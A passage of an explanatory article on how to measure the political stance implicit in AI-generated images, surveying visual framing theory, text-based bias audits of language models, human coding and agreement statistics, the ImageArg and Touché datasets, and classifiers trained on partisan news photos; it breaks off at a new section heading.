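# Measuring Implicit Political Stance in AI-Generated Images

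## How a picture takes a political side

An image generator, also called a text-to-image model, is an AI system that makes a picture from a written request. People use image generators to illustrate articles, lessons and campaign posts. Some of these concern contested issues, which are public questions on which large groups of citizens hold opposed positions, such as abortion, immigration or gun policy. A request for "an illustration for an article about gun policy" names an issue but no side. A picture of a father and daughter hunting at dawn would satisfy it, and so would a picture of candles on the pavement outside a school. Most viewers could guess which campaign would be more likely to print each picture on a leaflet, even though neither picture contains a written argument.

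A picture's stance is the position for or against something that it conveys to a viewer. The stance is implicit when it comes from what the picture shows and how it shows it, rather than from a written statement or the user's request. If a user asks for a poster in favour of gun control, the poster's stance is explicit. A lean is a tendency to favour one side of an issue across many images. One image that favours a side is weak evidence that the generator leans that way, but ninety out of a hundred would be hard to attribute to chance.

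Few studies directly measure the stance that AI-generated images take on contested issues. Most of the theory comes from research on news photography, advertising and political campaigns, and many of the auditing methods come from research on social stereotypes or chatbot text. Some of these theories and methods apply to generated images better than others.

### From a request to an image

Image generators learn from very large collections of pictures and their captions. In a common design, the diffusion model, the system turns the request into a list of numbers, starts from random visual noise and removes the noise in small steps, using the numbers to steer each step towards pictures that had similar captions in training. Other designs build the picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. Either way, the generator uses patterns from its training to fill in whatever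 the request doesn't specify, such as the age of the people, the weather or the flag on the wall. A newspaper photographer also chooses which details to show, but only from what was in front of the camera.

Chatbots often expand a user's request before passing it to the image generator, a step developers call prompt rewriting. A six-word request may reach the generator as a paragraph that already specifies the people, their clothes and the lighting. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, observed OpenAI changing their prompts in this way and suggest that this may explain why DALL-E's pictures of people at work favoured women.

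### Four levels of visual framing

Reese (2001), in *Prologue--Framing public life*, defines framing as how the media and their audiences organise and make sense of events and issues. A visual frame is a selection and arrangement of visible elements that favours one reading of an issue. Rodriguez and Dimitrova (2011) proposed four levels at which a coder (a person or model that labels images by written rules) can look for such frames. Kim and Chen (2026), in *Visual framing at scale*, apply these levels to photographs of Black Lives Matter protests. In their definitions, the denotative level is the literal, observable content, and the stylistic or semiotic level covers formal elements such as lighting, colour and composition. The connotative level covers the symbolic and emotional meanings viewers derive from the content and style together, and the ideological level covers the broader cultural,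 political or normative values the picture reflects.

Suppose an editor is choosing among three pictures for an article on immigration: a family at a fence, a crowd at a border, and workers in a field. At the denotative level, a coder lists only what each picture shows. The first has two adults, a small child and a metal fence. The second has several hundred people, mostly men, facing a line of officers. The third has six people bending over rows of lettuce, with crates and a truck behind them. Nothing in these lists is political yet, but the choice of what to depict has already narrowed what the article will seem to be about.

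Style also affects how people read a picture. The family picture might be a close-up, taken at the child's eye level in soft light. The crowd might appear from above and far away, under a grey sky, so that the bodies merge into one mass. The workers might be at middle distance in low sun, their faces under their hats. By convention, a close-up suggests intimacy, a long shot suggests social distance, and a high camera makes its subjects look weaker. No angle or distance has a fixed meaning, but these tendencies make some readings more likely than others.

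At the connotative level, the fence stands for exclusion and the child for innocence. The merged crowd suggests a flood or a siege. Field labour suggests honest effort and food on the table or, to another viewer, servitude. The ideological level concerns the values that these associations support: immigration as a duty towards people in need, as a danger to public order, or as a supply of labour. The field picture is hard to classify at this level because viewers can agree on what it shows and still interpret it differently. An employer who wants more work visas sees a contribution to the economy, a trade unionist worried about wages sees cheap competition, and a human-rights campaigner sees exploitation.

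Each level builds on the ones below it, so a change at a lower level can reverse the meaning at the top. If the camera is among the crowd, at eye level, with an exhausted woman in focus, the same several hundred people look like refugees instead of a siege. Kim and Chen similarly point out that detecting a police officer in a photograph with software doesn't establish whether the officer appears as a protector or a threat. An audit that only counted objects would therefore miss much of the stance, while one that judged only the ideological level would be hard to check, because readers couldn't tell which visible features had led to the label. Dan (2018) reports in *A Methodological Approach for Integrative Framing Analysis of Television News* that words and pictures in the same news story often carry different frames, so an auditor can't rely on the accompanying article to determine a picture's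 stance.

### Symbols, framing and caricature

Some pictures get their stance from a single object. A flag, a cross or a ribbon stands for a cause by convention, and a viewer who doesn't know the convention will miss the stance. Conventions also change. In 1754 Benjamin Franklin's newspaper printed a snake in eight pieces, each with the initials of a colony or region of British North America, over the words "JOIN, or DIE". In *What's Visual about "Visual Rhetoric"?*, Messaris, a scholar of visual communication, recounts Lester Olson's history of the image. At first, during a war with France, readers could take the snake as pro-British. Opponents of the Stamp Act, a British tax on the colonies, later reprinted the same drawing, and it took on the opposite meaning. An audit's list of partisan symbols would therefore need to take date and place into account.

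Framing can take a side without symbols, through selection, position and viewpoint. Political photographers have long shot candidates from slightly below to make them look powerful. Messaris (1994), in *Visual Literacy vs. Visual Manipulation*, describes a 1973 experiment by Mandell and Shaw, who showed college students a newscast with a political figure filmed at eye level, from twelve degrees below or from twelve degrees above. The lower the camera, the more powerful the students rated him. Although the students were taking media courses, only thirteen of the 78 who saw a high or low version showed any awareness of the angle when asked directly about camera angles. Messaris points out that some may have noticed the angle but thought it not worth mentioning, or lacked the vocabulary to describe it. Still, more of them would surely have noticed a slogan calling the man "a strong leader".

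Placing one thing next to another is also framing. A 1984 campaign video for Ronald Reagan cut back and forth between his inauguration and early-morning scenes of people going to work. Messaris and Nielsen asked viewers about the purpose of the sequence and counted how many mentioned an intended connection between Reagan and the other images. Among viewers without a college education, 22 percent did, compared with 59 percent of college-educated viewers and 87 percent of television professionals. For an advertisement that intercut fruit preserves with country life, the figures were 50, 100 and 100 percent. Fewer people in every group mentioned the political association than the commercial one, though a study with one example of each can't show that politics was the reason. The method again depends on viewers being able to describe what they saw.

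Caricature expresses a judgment of a person, usually openly. In an imaginary drawing of a finance minister as a pig at a trough, exaggeration enlarges a physical trait, perhaps a heavy jaw, until it looks like a trait of character. The metaphor then applies to the minister what people believe about pigs, chiefly that they are greedy. A label on the trough that reads "pensions" shows what he is greedy for, which viewers could not otherwise work out. Franklin relied on labels in much the same way around 1766, when he portrayed Britain as a woman whose severed arms and legs bore the names of American colonies, without which viewers would see only a mutilated woman.

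Without such anchors, a caricature can be misread. A July 2008 cover of the *New Yorker* showed Barack Obama in Muslim dress and Michelle Obama as a sixties radical, with a portrait resembling Osama bin Laden on the wall and an American flag burning in the fireplace. The magazine meant to ridicule the people who spread rumours about the couple, and it exaggerated those rumours by combining them in one scene. The drawing's title, "The Politics of Fear", appeared only on the contents page. Many critics complained that a viewer who saw only the cover could take it as an attack on the Obamas.

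An unrequested caricature from an image generator would probably be milder than any of these. If someone asked for a plain portrait of two rival candidates and one of them regularly came out with a sneer, the exaggeration would make that candidate look worse, though few users would call it caricature.

### Claims without a grammar

The *New Yorker* affair arose because the cover had no means of expressing that what it showed was untrue. In a chapter of the 2001 book *Framing Public Life*, Messaris and Abraham argue that gaps of this kind help give pictures their power to frame an issue. *Catch me if you can*, by Geise and Maubach, cites that chapter for the points that pictures resemble what they show and have no explicit "propositional syntax". This means that pictures have no standard equivalents of words such as "because", "most" and "not", which tell a reader how the parts of a sentence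 fit together into a claim. The picture of the crowd at the border can only show one crowd, in one place, near some officers, so it cannot state that immigration causes disorder or that most immigrants are young men.

Viewers supply the connection between the things a picture shows. *Syntactic Indeterminacy*, an open textbook chapter from LibreTexts, gives the harmless example of smiling people at an amusement park. Most viewers connect the happiness with the park, although nothing in the picture states that the park caused it. Viewers of the border picture make the same step from "next to" to "because of", which gives the picture its political force. Because they make that step themselves, an opponent has no sentence to quote and rebut, and the editor can reply that the picture merely shows a crowd. The chapter also raises the plausible idea, though only as a conditional, that people may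 find an idea more persuasive when they have helped to construct it.

According to Kim and Chen, a written report can make protesters look illegitimate by leaving out their reasons or relying on officials for its account. A news photograph of a protest can't do either directly, but selecting scenes of confrontation or visible weapons has a similar effect. Sherwin and a co-author argued in 2007 that lawyers' visual displays in court also prompt associations that jurors and other viewers may not be aware of, and are then less likely to examine critically.

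A claim is even easier to deny when it lies in a set of pictures. Messaris discusses Barbara Biesecker's reading of *The Greatest Generation*, Tom Brokaw's book about Americans who lived through the Depression and the Second World War, which pairs life stories with photographs. Its last seventeen portraits are of fourteen white men, two white women and the Hawaiian senator Daniel Inouye. Biesecker thinks this selection carries a message about who counts, and Messaris thinks readers might have resisted that message if Brokaw had put it in words. One enthusiastic Amazon reviewer praised the book for showing how diverse that generation was. No single portrait is open to objection. Someone who audits an image generator faces roughly the same problem, since a lean exists only across many images and each one alone has an innocent explanation.

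Not everyone accepts that pictures are so limited. Sol Worth's article "Pictures Can't Say Ain't" makes an older and blunter version of the argument, and Messaris himself objects that Worth treats the limits as fixed, when they depend on conventions that makers and viewers keep revising. Readers have misunderstood satire in words too, most famously in *Huckleberry Finn*. Image makers have also found ways to build something close to an argument. One protest graphic superimposes the American flag, the well-known photograph of children fleeing napalm in Vietnam, and the face of Cardinal Spellman, a strong supporter of the war. Messaris notes that the cardinal, in the foreground, seems to turn his back on the children, so the image accuses a specific man without relying on a caption.

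The philosophical paper *Pictures Have Propositional Content* goes further and holds that the usual arguments from negation, properly understood, support the view in its title. The disagreement matters less for measurement than one might expect, because Messaris and Abraham's argument requires only that pictures have no sign for "because" or "most". A picture may well lack such signs and still have content that is true or false, such as that a family is standing at a fence.

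A row of pictures can imply causes that a single image lacks, because people who have grown up with films read the row as a story. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) had four recent generators from OpenAI and Google make about 2,400 images as photographs, storyboards or comics, and classified by hand whether the answer each image implied to a test question was biased, counter-biased or neutral. Storyboards and comics were judged biased more often than photographs, which the habit of reading pictures as a story may help explain. The test concerned social stereotypes, not positions on contested issues, so the result is at most a hint that an illustrated sequence about immigration would show more political stance than a single picture.

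The theory of news photographs fits generated images badly in one respect. Photographs also persuade by documenting that something took place, which LibreTexts' *Indexicality* treats as a separate source of their power. A photo editor criticized for the border picture can answer that the crowd was really there. Nobody can defend a generated crowd this way, because its size, its sex ratio and the officers' shields all came from the request, its rewriting or the generator, even if nobody intended the result.

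### What audits of text can and cannot see

Research on political bias in AI has dealt mostly with the text that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce. The oldest approach gives the model a questionnaire made for people, often the Political Compass Test, which converts agreement or disagreement with propositions into a position on an economic and a social axis. The method is easy to run and repeat, but it is fragile. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), the models' descriptions of their own default position were centrist, while their answers to the individual propositions placed them in the libertarian left.

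*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combines questionnaires with three other methods, one of which compares vocabulary. From speeches by members of the US Congress, Rozado extracted 1,000 two-word terms typical of Democrats ("gun violence", "minimum wage") and 1,000 typical of Republicans ("balanced budget", "southern border"). He then compared how far each model's use of these terms diverged from the Democrats' use and from the Republicans' use. He measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two frequency distributions are identical and rises as they become more different. To check the method, he applied partisan terms to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with an independent rating of the outlets' bias.

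For the remaining two methods, Rozado used another language model to label policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and to score the tone of passages about 290 public figures as negative, neutral or positive. He then put all four results on a common scale and averaged them. The conversational models leaned left on every method, to varying degrees. Base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, scored near the centre on the questionnaires but leaned slightly left on the other three measures. Rozado suspects that their often incoherent answers added noise to the questionnaire scores. A score near zero can come from balance or from noise, and averaging labels over a batch of pictures creates the same ambiguity.

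A newer line of work gives the models ordinary writing tasks, because voters more often ask a chatbot to draft something than to declare its politics. IssueBench, the best-known tool of this kind, has 3,916 templates taken from real users' requests. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted it to the Swedish election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy propositions with 77 templates and with neutral, positive and negative wordings, and gave the resulting 24,717 prompts to six models. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles across the issues. ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often, and Grok differed most on topics such as migration, crime and gender. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but no model's distances to the parties differed significantly from one another after correction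 for the number of comparisons. What the models wrote depended heavily on the issue and the task, which is a reason not to sum up any system in one ideological score.

Other evaluations from 2026 vary the situation in which the model has to take a position:

- *PoliticsBench* (2026) uses twenty role-play scenarios of four stages each, because many commercial models have instructions that stop them from answering openly political questions.
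- *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives openly downloadable models hypothetical international conflicts, and in some tasks asks them to defend the alleged aggressor.
- *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) works with real posts by politicians from ruling and opposition camps in several countries. It found differences between models and countries, and only limited consistency when the researchers changed the method of prompting.

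All of these methods need words to score. A picture of a family at a fence contains no answer to a proposition, no adjectives near a politician's name from which to judge tone, and no two-word terms unless it shows a sign. Political cues can be lost if an auditor has a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, describe the picture and then scores the description. For example, "a large group of people near a border fence" fits both the siege and the refugees because it omits the height of the camera, the colour of the sky and whether there are children.

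A balanced result for a chatbot's essays also does not show that its pictures are balanced. The essays come from the language model, while the pictures may come from a separate generator that has different training data and was not tested in the text audit. An image audit also has to measure framing, which text audits can most easily leave out. Bruinsma and colleagues distinguish the stance that a text supplies from its framing. An essay for harsher sentences may focus on victims, public order or the authority of the state, and it counts as support in each case. A label of "supports" or "opposes" still records the essay's main point, but an illustration has no main point apart from its framing.

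## Human coding of stance in images

The most direct way to determine a picture's political stance is to show it to people and ask them. Researchers call this coding, and the written rules that coders follow a codebook. Automated methods also depend on coding, since researchers can check a machine's labels only against human labels. Existing codebooks come mostly from work on tweets, web images and news photographs, and researchers auditing an image generator would have to adapt them.

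### What coders are asked

An auditor might generate a hundred pictures from one neutral prompt about immigration, which names the issue but no side. If coders label each picture separately, the auditor can measure the lean by counting labels. But a coder who sees the pictures one at a time may not notice that all hundred show people crossing a border and none shows an immigrant at work. Coders would catch this pattern if they labeled the whole batch together, but the auditor would then have one data point instead of a hundred.

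The wording of the question matters just as much. "Which side's campaign would be more likely to use this picture?" measures stance, "Does the picture show immigrants in a good light?" measures tone, and "How does it make you feel?" measures the coder's emotional reaction. For a picture of a crying child at a fence, a coder might answer "the side that wants to admit more people", "neither good nor bad" and "sad". An auditor who interpreted the sadness as opposition to immigration would assign the picture to the wrong side.

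Coders can answer with a simple choice (for, against, neither) or with a point on a scale. A seven-point scale separates a slight stance from a strong one, though one coder's 5 may be another's 6. Both formats assume that whatever supports one side counts against the other, but an employer and a campaigner for migrants' rights could each use the same picture of field workers. Coders can instead rate support for each side separately, as judges did for images from the web in *Overview of Touché 2023* (Bondarenko, Fröbe and colleagues, 2023). The judges scored each on-topic image from 0 to 2 on how well it supported each side, and could give any combination except a 2 for both.

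Codebooks also need an option for pictures that take no side, because coders who lack one will guess. But a coder may see no stance because the picture is off topic, bland or equally supportive of both sides, or because she doesn't recognise a symbol. Merging these cases can distort the result. Moebius, Enderling and Bachinger (2023), in *Jean-Luc Picard at Touché 2023*, had three people label 1,938 images as off-topic, for, against or neutral. They used the label that at least two coders chose, and counted the image as neutral if all three differed. "Neutral" therefore covered both images that people found balanced and images that one coder had called "for" and another "against". In an audit, this rule would make a generator look more even-handed the more its pictures divided the coders.

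Training usually combines a manual, a trial round and a discussion of the hard cases. Moebius and colleagues worked without a written guideline, found low agreement and recommended using one in future. For the 2023 version of ImageArg, a collection of tweets with images, Liu, Elaraby and colleagues (*Overview of ImageArg-2023*, 2023) admitted only crowdworkers who had more than 5,000 approved tasks, an approval rate of at least 95 percent and at least 70 percent accuracy in labeling sample tweets. An accuracy test like this keeps out careless workers, but it may also exclude careful ones whose politics lead them to read a picture differently from the researchers who wrote the answer key.

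When trained coders still disagree about a picture, a team can take a majority vote, ask an expert, have the coders discuss it, or drop the picture. Dropping pictures leaves a clean dataset, but it tends to remove those with the least obvious stance, and an audit of implicit stance needs them.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders who label pictures at random will still agree on some of them, and if both give the same answer most of the time they will agree on most. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

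kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images that both coders labeled the same way. Expected agreement is the share they would have labeled the same way if each had used the labels in the same proportions as they actually did, but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

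Suppose two coders each mark 80 of 100 pictures as leaning, and they give the same label to 74. If they had assigned those labels at random, we would expect both to say "leaning" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the pictures and "not leaning" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total expected agreement of 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or only about 0.19, despite the 74 percent agreement. The coders agreed that 67 pictures lean and that 7 do not, and they split on the other 26. Of the 20 pictures the first coder marked as not leaning, the second coder agreed on 7, when 4 would be expected by chance.

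If each coder had marked 50 pictures as leaning, the same 74 matches would have given a kappa of 0.48. This is a problem for audits because nearly all the pictures from a generator that leans will fall in one category, which lowers kappa even when the coders work carefully. Publishing the full counts along with kappa lets readers see whether this has happened.

Both coders in the example also label 80 in 100 pictures as leaning, but they often disagree about which ones. So the total can seem reliable even when the individual labels are not. Researchers could check for this by mixing in pictures of politically neutral subjects, such as a bowl of fruit. A coder who labels most of those "leaning" too is probably doing so out of habit.

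Studies with more than two coders often report Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which make a similar correction and also have a maximum of 1. By a common convention with arbitrary cut-offs, values from about 0.2 to 0.4 are "fair", up to 0.6 "moderate" and up to 0.8 "substantial".

### Tweets with images

*ImageArg* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) began as a study of when an image makes an argument more persuasive. Crowdworkers saw whole tweets, text and image together, and first decided whether each tweet supported gun control, opposed it, was neutral or was irrelevant. If a tweet took a side, they rated how convincing its text was alone, from 0 to 4, and then rated the text and image together. The image's persuasiveness score was the increase between the two ratings, averaged over three coders, and an image that weakened the tweet counted as zero. Coders also sorted the images into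 six types: statistics, testimony, anecdote, slogan, scene photo and symbolic photo. For images that scored above 0.5, they recorded whether the image appealed to logic, emotion or the credibility of a source.

This first version contains 1,003 tweets, all about gun control. Alpha for stance was 0.76, which is high for a political judgment. However, this figure covers only the tweets that remained after the team discarded 36 percent of the data for lack of an agreed stance for or against. In small pilots, alpha for stance was 0.62 on immigration and 0.69 on abortion.

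Coders agreed less on the types of appeal. When they had to choose one of the three, alpha was 0.20. The team then asked a separate yes-or-no question about each appeal and required a short written reason, and alpha rose to between 0.51 and 0.58. Some of the remaining disagreement seems to come from differences between coders, since one would see sadness or anxiety in an image that left another unmoved.

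The 2023 version added 1,141 tweets about abortion and brought the number about gun control to 1,173. Coders for this version also reported how confident they were. For gun control, alpha was 0.65 over all answers and 0.74 over those given with extreme confidence, and the team kept only the extremely confident answers.

In 2022 Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict a tweet's stance from its text, its image or both. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random supporting tweet above a random opposing one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Text alone scored 0.527, images alone 0.472 and the two together 0.417. The team concluded that the image was redundant, but this is weak evidence because even the text classifier was barely better than chance. The image classifier also relied on a network trained to recognise objects, which was unlikely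 to interpret slogans and symbols well.

*Argumentative Stance Prediction* (Sharma, Gupta and Bilalpur, 2023) tested better models on the enlarged dataset and scored them by F1, which combines the share of a system's "support" labels that are right with the share of supporting tweets that it finds. A group of language models that read only the text and voted on the answer reached 0.817. The best system with images, which turned each image into a short written description, reached 0.677. Sharma and colleagues point out that many images were posters with statements on them, which models built to recognise objects handle badly.

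Their result was an entry in a 2023 competition on the same data, where images did seem to help. The winner combined text with images and scored 0.865. The second-placed team scored 0.851 by adding to each tweet the words that software had extracted from its image. No entry that used only the tweet's own text scored above 0.817. The teams also used different language models and different methods of expanding the training data, so images may not account for the whole gap. Some of what the images contributed was text printed inside them.

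None of this shows that pictures without text carry little stance, because the coders labelled whole tweets, on the assumption that text and image take the same side, and nobody labelled an image alone. A photograph of a pistol on a table could count as "support" in one tweet and "oppose" in another, depending on the words, so no classifier could infer the label from the picture alone. Only 259 of the 1,003 images passed the threshold for making their tweet more persuasive. A generated illustration has no accompanying tweet, so an auditor needs labels from coders who saw only the picture. Those coders would probably agree less often than ImageArg's did.

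People can read an argument from a picture when its maker intended one. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Vision is the Challenge for Visual Reasoning*, collected 1,611 advertisements and cartoons, leaving out any with text that directly stated the conclusion. One shows a polar bear on a shrinking ice floe to argue that industry should pollute less. In a sample of 100 cases, people picked which of three visual details supported a given conclusion, and they were right 98 percent of the time. But the team had looked for images that were easy to interpret, discarded about half of those it first gathered, and recorded only one possible interpretation of each. An image's political stance is likely to be harder to read when nobody intended it.

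### Images for and against

Touché, a yearly competition in computational argumentation, comes closer to the auditor's problem. From 2022 it included a task in which a program received a question such as "Should bottled water be banned?" and had to find ten web images in favour and ten against.

The scoring comes from *Image Retrieval for Arguments Using Stance-Aware Query Expansion*, by Kiesel, Reichenbach and colleagues. An image had to be on topic, be argumentative (support some side) and support the side for which the program had returned it. According to Touché's *Image Retrieval for Arguments 2022*, five crowdworkers judged each image in that year's round. A statistical method called MACE combined their answers, giving more weight to workers estimated to be reliable, and experts decided the uncertain cases. In the best entry, 88 percent of the images were on topic, 77 percent were argumentative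 and 43 percent supported the correct side.

That last figure is worse than it looks. Schreieder and Braker (2023), in *Touché 2022 Best of Labs*, returned to the same data with a better search method and tried several ways of sorting the results into "for" and "against". The best got 48.5 percent right, compared with 44.3 percent for random assignment, and no method beat the simple baselines by a statistically significant margin. Random assignment did so well because the data held many more images in favour than against, just as the two coders in the kappa example agreed so often because one answer was much more common. Of the images randomly assigned to "for", 66 percent belonged there, compared with 22 percent of those assigned to "against".

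The 2023 round used new questions and left out images with more than about twenty words on them, to concentrate on pictures. Scores fell, and Touché's *Image Retrieval for Arguments 2023* reports that the best entry scored 79 percent for being on topic, 34 percent for being argumentative and 22 percent for being on the right side. The organisers blame the drop on questions that were hard to picture, and they report that no entry predicted stance better than chance. These programs extract far less information from a picture than current vision-language models do, so their failure doesn't show how well a newer model would agree with human coders.

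The human judges also had trouble agreeing. Two volunteers labelled 6,692 images in 2023, and on the three topics they both covered, Fleiss' kappa was 0.38 for whether an image was on topic, 0.34 for support and 0.31 for opposition. Ignoring the difference between relevant and highly relevant images raised kappa to 0.45 for support and 0.52 for opposition. The judges therefore agreed more on whether an image supported a side than on how strongly it did, which is a reason to prefer a scale with fewer levels.

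Schreieder and Braker examined misclassified images and listed what makes stance hard to recognise, including irony and missing background knowledge. For example, viewers will take a picture of a burning forest as support for the claim that humans are changing the climate only if they connect the two. Another example is a chart of the parties' views on legal abortion. A Democrat who sees that their party favours it may count the chart as support, while a Republican may draw the opposite conclusion. More training would not make these two coders agree, since neither has misread the chart.

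By 2025 teams could generate images instead of searching for them, but the organisers had dropped the sorting into "for" and "against". *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes 128 short claims, such as "Cars make it easy to transport things". For each claim, an expert imagined a fitting picture and named two things it should show, in this case a car and things being transported. Two annotators then scored each image from 0 to 2 for each of the two things. The organisers excluded thirteen claims that were too ambiguous or too hard to visualise.

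The best set of generated images scored 0.96 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, and the best set of retrieved images scored 0.86. The winning team had language models write a detailed prompt for each claim, and a person checked the pictures and revised the prompt when something was missing. Images that the generator Stable Diffusion made from the claim alone scored only 0.84. The organisers show a retrieved image for the claim about cars that contains both required elements but fails to convey the claim. A high score therefore means that a picture contains the requested things, but does not guarantee that viewers will infer the intended stance.

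### The same pictures, two parties

The abortion chart suggests that some disagreement between coders follows party lines. Gasparyan and Sirotkina (2024), in *Decoding Visual Sentiment of Political Imagery*, tested this on 816 images of migrant caravans, 315 from the X accounts of American news outlets and 501 from stock image sources. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in April 2022 and another 2,000 in March 2024, and used the answers of self-identified Democrats and Republicans. Each participant rated ten randomly chosen images from 1 to 7 on four questions: whether the image showed its subjects in a negative or positive light, whether the people in it were dangerous or harmless, whether they were vulnerable or safe, and whether the image was a faulty or accurate representation of what had happened.

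The researchers averaged each image's ratings within each party. On the first two questions, they classed an average of 3 or below as negative, 5 or above as positive, and anything in between as neutral. The table gives the number of images in each class, with "dangerous" counted as negative and "harmless" as positive.

| Question and party | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, rated by Democrats | 32 | 701 | 83 |
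| Light, rated by Republicans | 212 | 547 | 57 |
| Danger, rated by Democrats | 20 | 493 | 303 |
| Danger, rated by Republicans | 77 | 630 | 109 |

Republican coders saw a negative portrayal in 26 percent of the images and Democratic coders in 4 percent. On the question about danger, the two groups differed more at the harmless end of the scale, with Democrats rating the people harmless in 303 images and Republicans in 109. Their ratings for vulnerability and accuracy were similar, so the partisan gap depends on the question.

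The counts don't show how large the disagreement over any single image was. If Republicans gave an image an average rating of 2.9 and Democrats 3.1, it would be negative for Republicans and neutral for Democrats, even though the two averages barely differed. A party's average can also be neutral when its members are split between ratings of 1 and 7.

The participants were also not asked about stance. A Republican might think a crowd photograph shows migrants in a bad light while a Democrat finds it neutral, yet both might name the same campaign as more likely to print it. The study is good evidence of a partisan gap in perceived tone, but it leaves open whether the parties differ as much in perceived stance.

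Gasparyan and Sirotkina also trained neural networks to predict both parties' labels. On the question about light, the network they selected correctly predicted 83 percent of the Democratic labels and 64 percent of the Republican ones. Labeling every image "neutral" would have done about as well, since 86 percent of all the images were neutral for Democrats and 67 percent were neutral for Republicans.

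### What to do when coders disagree

When coders disagree along party lines, the result of a majority vote depends on whom the auditor happened to recruit. Suppose six Democrats and four Republicans code a picture of a crowd at a border. The Democrats see no stance, and the Republicans see a case against immigration. A majority vote records no stance, but with four Democrats and six Republicans it would have recorded a stance against immigration. Majority voting is simple and works well when errors are scattered, as when one coder in ten clicks the wrong button. Gasparyan and Sirotkina point out a related fault in averaging, which is that strong ratings in opposite directions cancel and come out as neutral. Methods like MACE could make things worse, because a lone Republican among Democrats may depart from the others often enough to look unreliable.

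Gasparyan and Sirotkina therefore recommend a separate label for each party. The crowd picture would then be labeled "no stance" for Democrats and "against immigration" for Republicans, regardless of which party had more raters. The main drawback is the cost of collecting enough ratings. Their surveys produced about sixty per image before exclusions, which would be hard to match for the thousands of images in a large audit. American party labels also exclude independents, and they warn that other countries and topics need other divisions.

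A pair of labels also doesn't settle whether the generator leans. An auditor could count a picture as leaning only when coders from both parties place it on the same side, and report the disputed pictures separately. This rule is cautious, but the main count would omit any lean that only one side notices, and complaints about political bias are often about such leans.

The third option is to have coders record visible features instead of stance: how many people the picture shows, whether any of them are children or police officers, whether there is a flag, whether the camera looks down. These features belong to the lower two of the four levels of visual framing, where Democrats and Republicans should mostly give the same answers. Coders can still disagree, though. In ImageArg's pilot on abortion, alpha for the type of image was only 0.57, largely because coders couldn't agree on whether a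 photograph showed a scene or served as a symbol.

The larger problem is inferring stance from features. An auditor can report that 40 of 100 pictures about immigration contain police officers, but someone still has to decide whether police officers count against immigration. Touché's picture for the claim about cars shows that a list of elements can be correct without capturing the point. Coding features at least replaces hundreds of private judgments with one published rule that critics can dispute.

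An audit could combine these options. It could settle visible features by majority vote, since most errors there are slips, collect party labels for a smaller sample of the pictures, and check which features go with which labels. If both parties tend to read pictures with police officers as arguments against immigration, the auditor has grounds to treat police officers as a sign of that stance in the remaining pictures. If only Republicans read them that way, using a count of police officers to measure stance would adopt one party's reading.

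## Classifiers trained on pictures from partisan sources

Having people from both parties code every picture quickly becomes expensive, so researchers training a classifier have often used a cheaper label, the picture's publisher. They label every image from a left-leaning news site "left" and every image from a right-leaning site "right", then train a model to predict the label from the image alone. Unlike probes, which read ideology from a model's internal activations, the classifier needs only the finished picture, so it could also score a generated image that never had a publisher. The score would predict which side would have published the picture if it had come from a partisan source. That can differ from which side the picture favours, which is what an auditor wants to know.

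### A million news images

Thomas and Kovashka (2019), in *Predicting the Politics of an Image Using Webly Supervised Data*, defined an image's political bias as whether it came from a left-leaning or a right-leaning source. They took a list of outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news media on a left–right scale, and searched those outlets for images on issues such as immigration, LGBT rights and welfare. They collected about 1.86 million images, along with the articles they illustrated. Outlets often run the same picture of the same event, so Thomas and Kovashka removed duplicates, which left 1,079,588 images. If a picture had appeared on both sides, they kept it on the side where it was more common. A photograph published by three right-leaning sources and one left-leaning source was therefore labelled only "right".

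Pictures with the same label can have very little in common. A border wall, children behind bars and a politician at a lectern can all illustrate immigration. To make the learning easier, Thomas and Kovashka first trained a network to predict the source from each image together with a numerical summary of its article. Then they removed the text, froze the visual part of the network and trained a simple classifier on the image features that part extracted. They expected the article to account for much of the topic, so that the visual part would learn cues that the words didn't supply.

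On 75,148 images held back from training, the classifier identified the correct political side 71.2 percent of the time, where guessing would get about half. A standard network trained on images alone got 67.8 percent. A version that also had the article's text at test time got 80.3 percent.

They also paid crowdworkers to judge whether 3,237 images favoured the left, favoured the right or were unclear, with at least three workers per image. Only 993 of these images, or 31 percent, got a "left" or "right" from a majority, though the dataset gave every one of them a partisan label. The workers' 14,327 sets of answers cost $4,771, about 33 cents each. At that price, three sets for every image in the dataset would have cost about a million dollars, which explains the appeal of labelling images by their source instead.

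On the images with a clear majority, the classifier's accuracy fell to 62.0 percent, averaged over eight kinds of cue that workers reported using. It did best on pictures of groups of people (76.8 percent) and barely beat guessing, at 52.1 percent, on pictures where workers had relied on the most common cue, a well-known person. The version with article text beat the image-only classifier by nine points at predicting the source, but by less than one point at predicting the workers' labels. Thomas and Kovashka suspect that it had learned from author names and page headers, which identify a publisher but have nothing to do with the picture.

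In defence of source labels, they point out that workers who chose a side usually chose the source's side, and did so more often after reading the article. The first finding is decent evidence that the labels are reasonable for pictures with a visible stance. The second is weaker evidence, because workers who have read the article may be judging it rather than the picture.

Researchers still use the shortcut of labeling pictures by their source. In *Multimodal Political Bias Identification and Neutralization*, Bernard, Pleimling and colleagues (2025) scored news sites from −1 for far left to 1 for right and trained a model on the same dataset, so that software could replace a news picture with a "less biased" one. Their results are preliminary, and they note that the dataset has no neutral sources. A score near zero would therefore mean only that a picture resembles both sides' pictures about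 equally.

### Legislators' photographs

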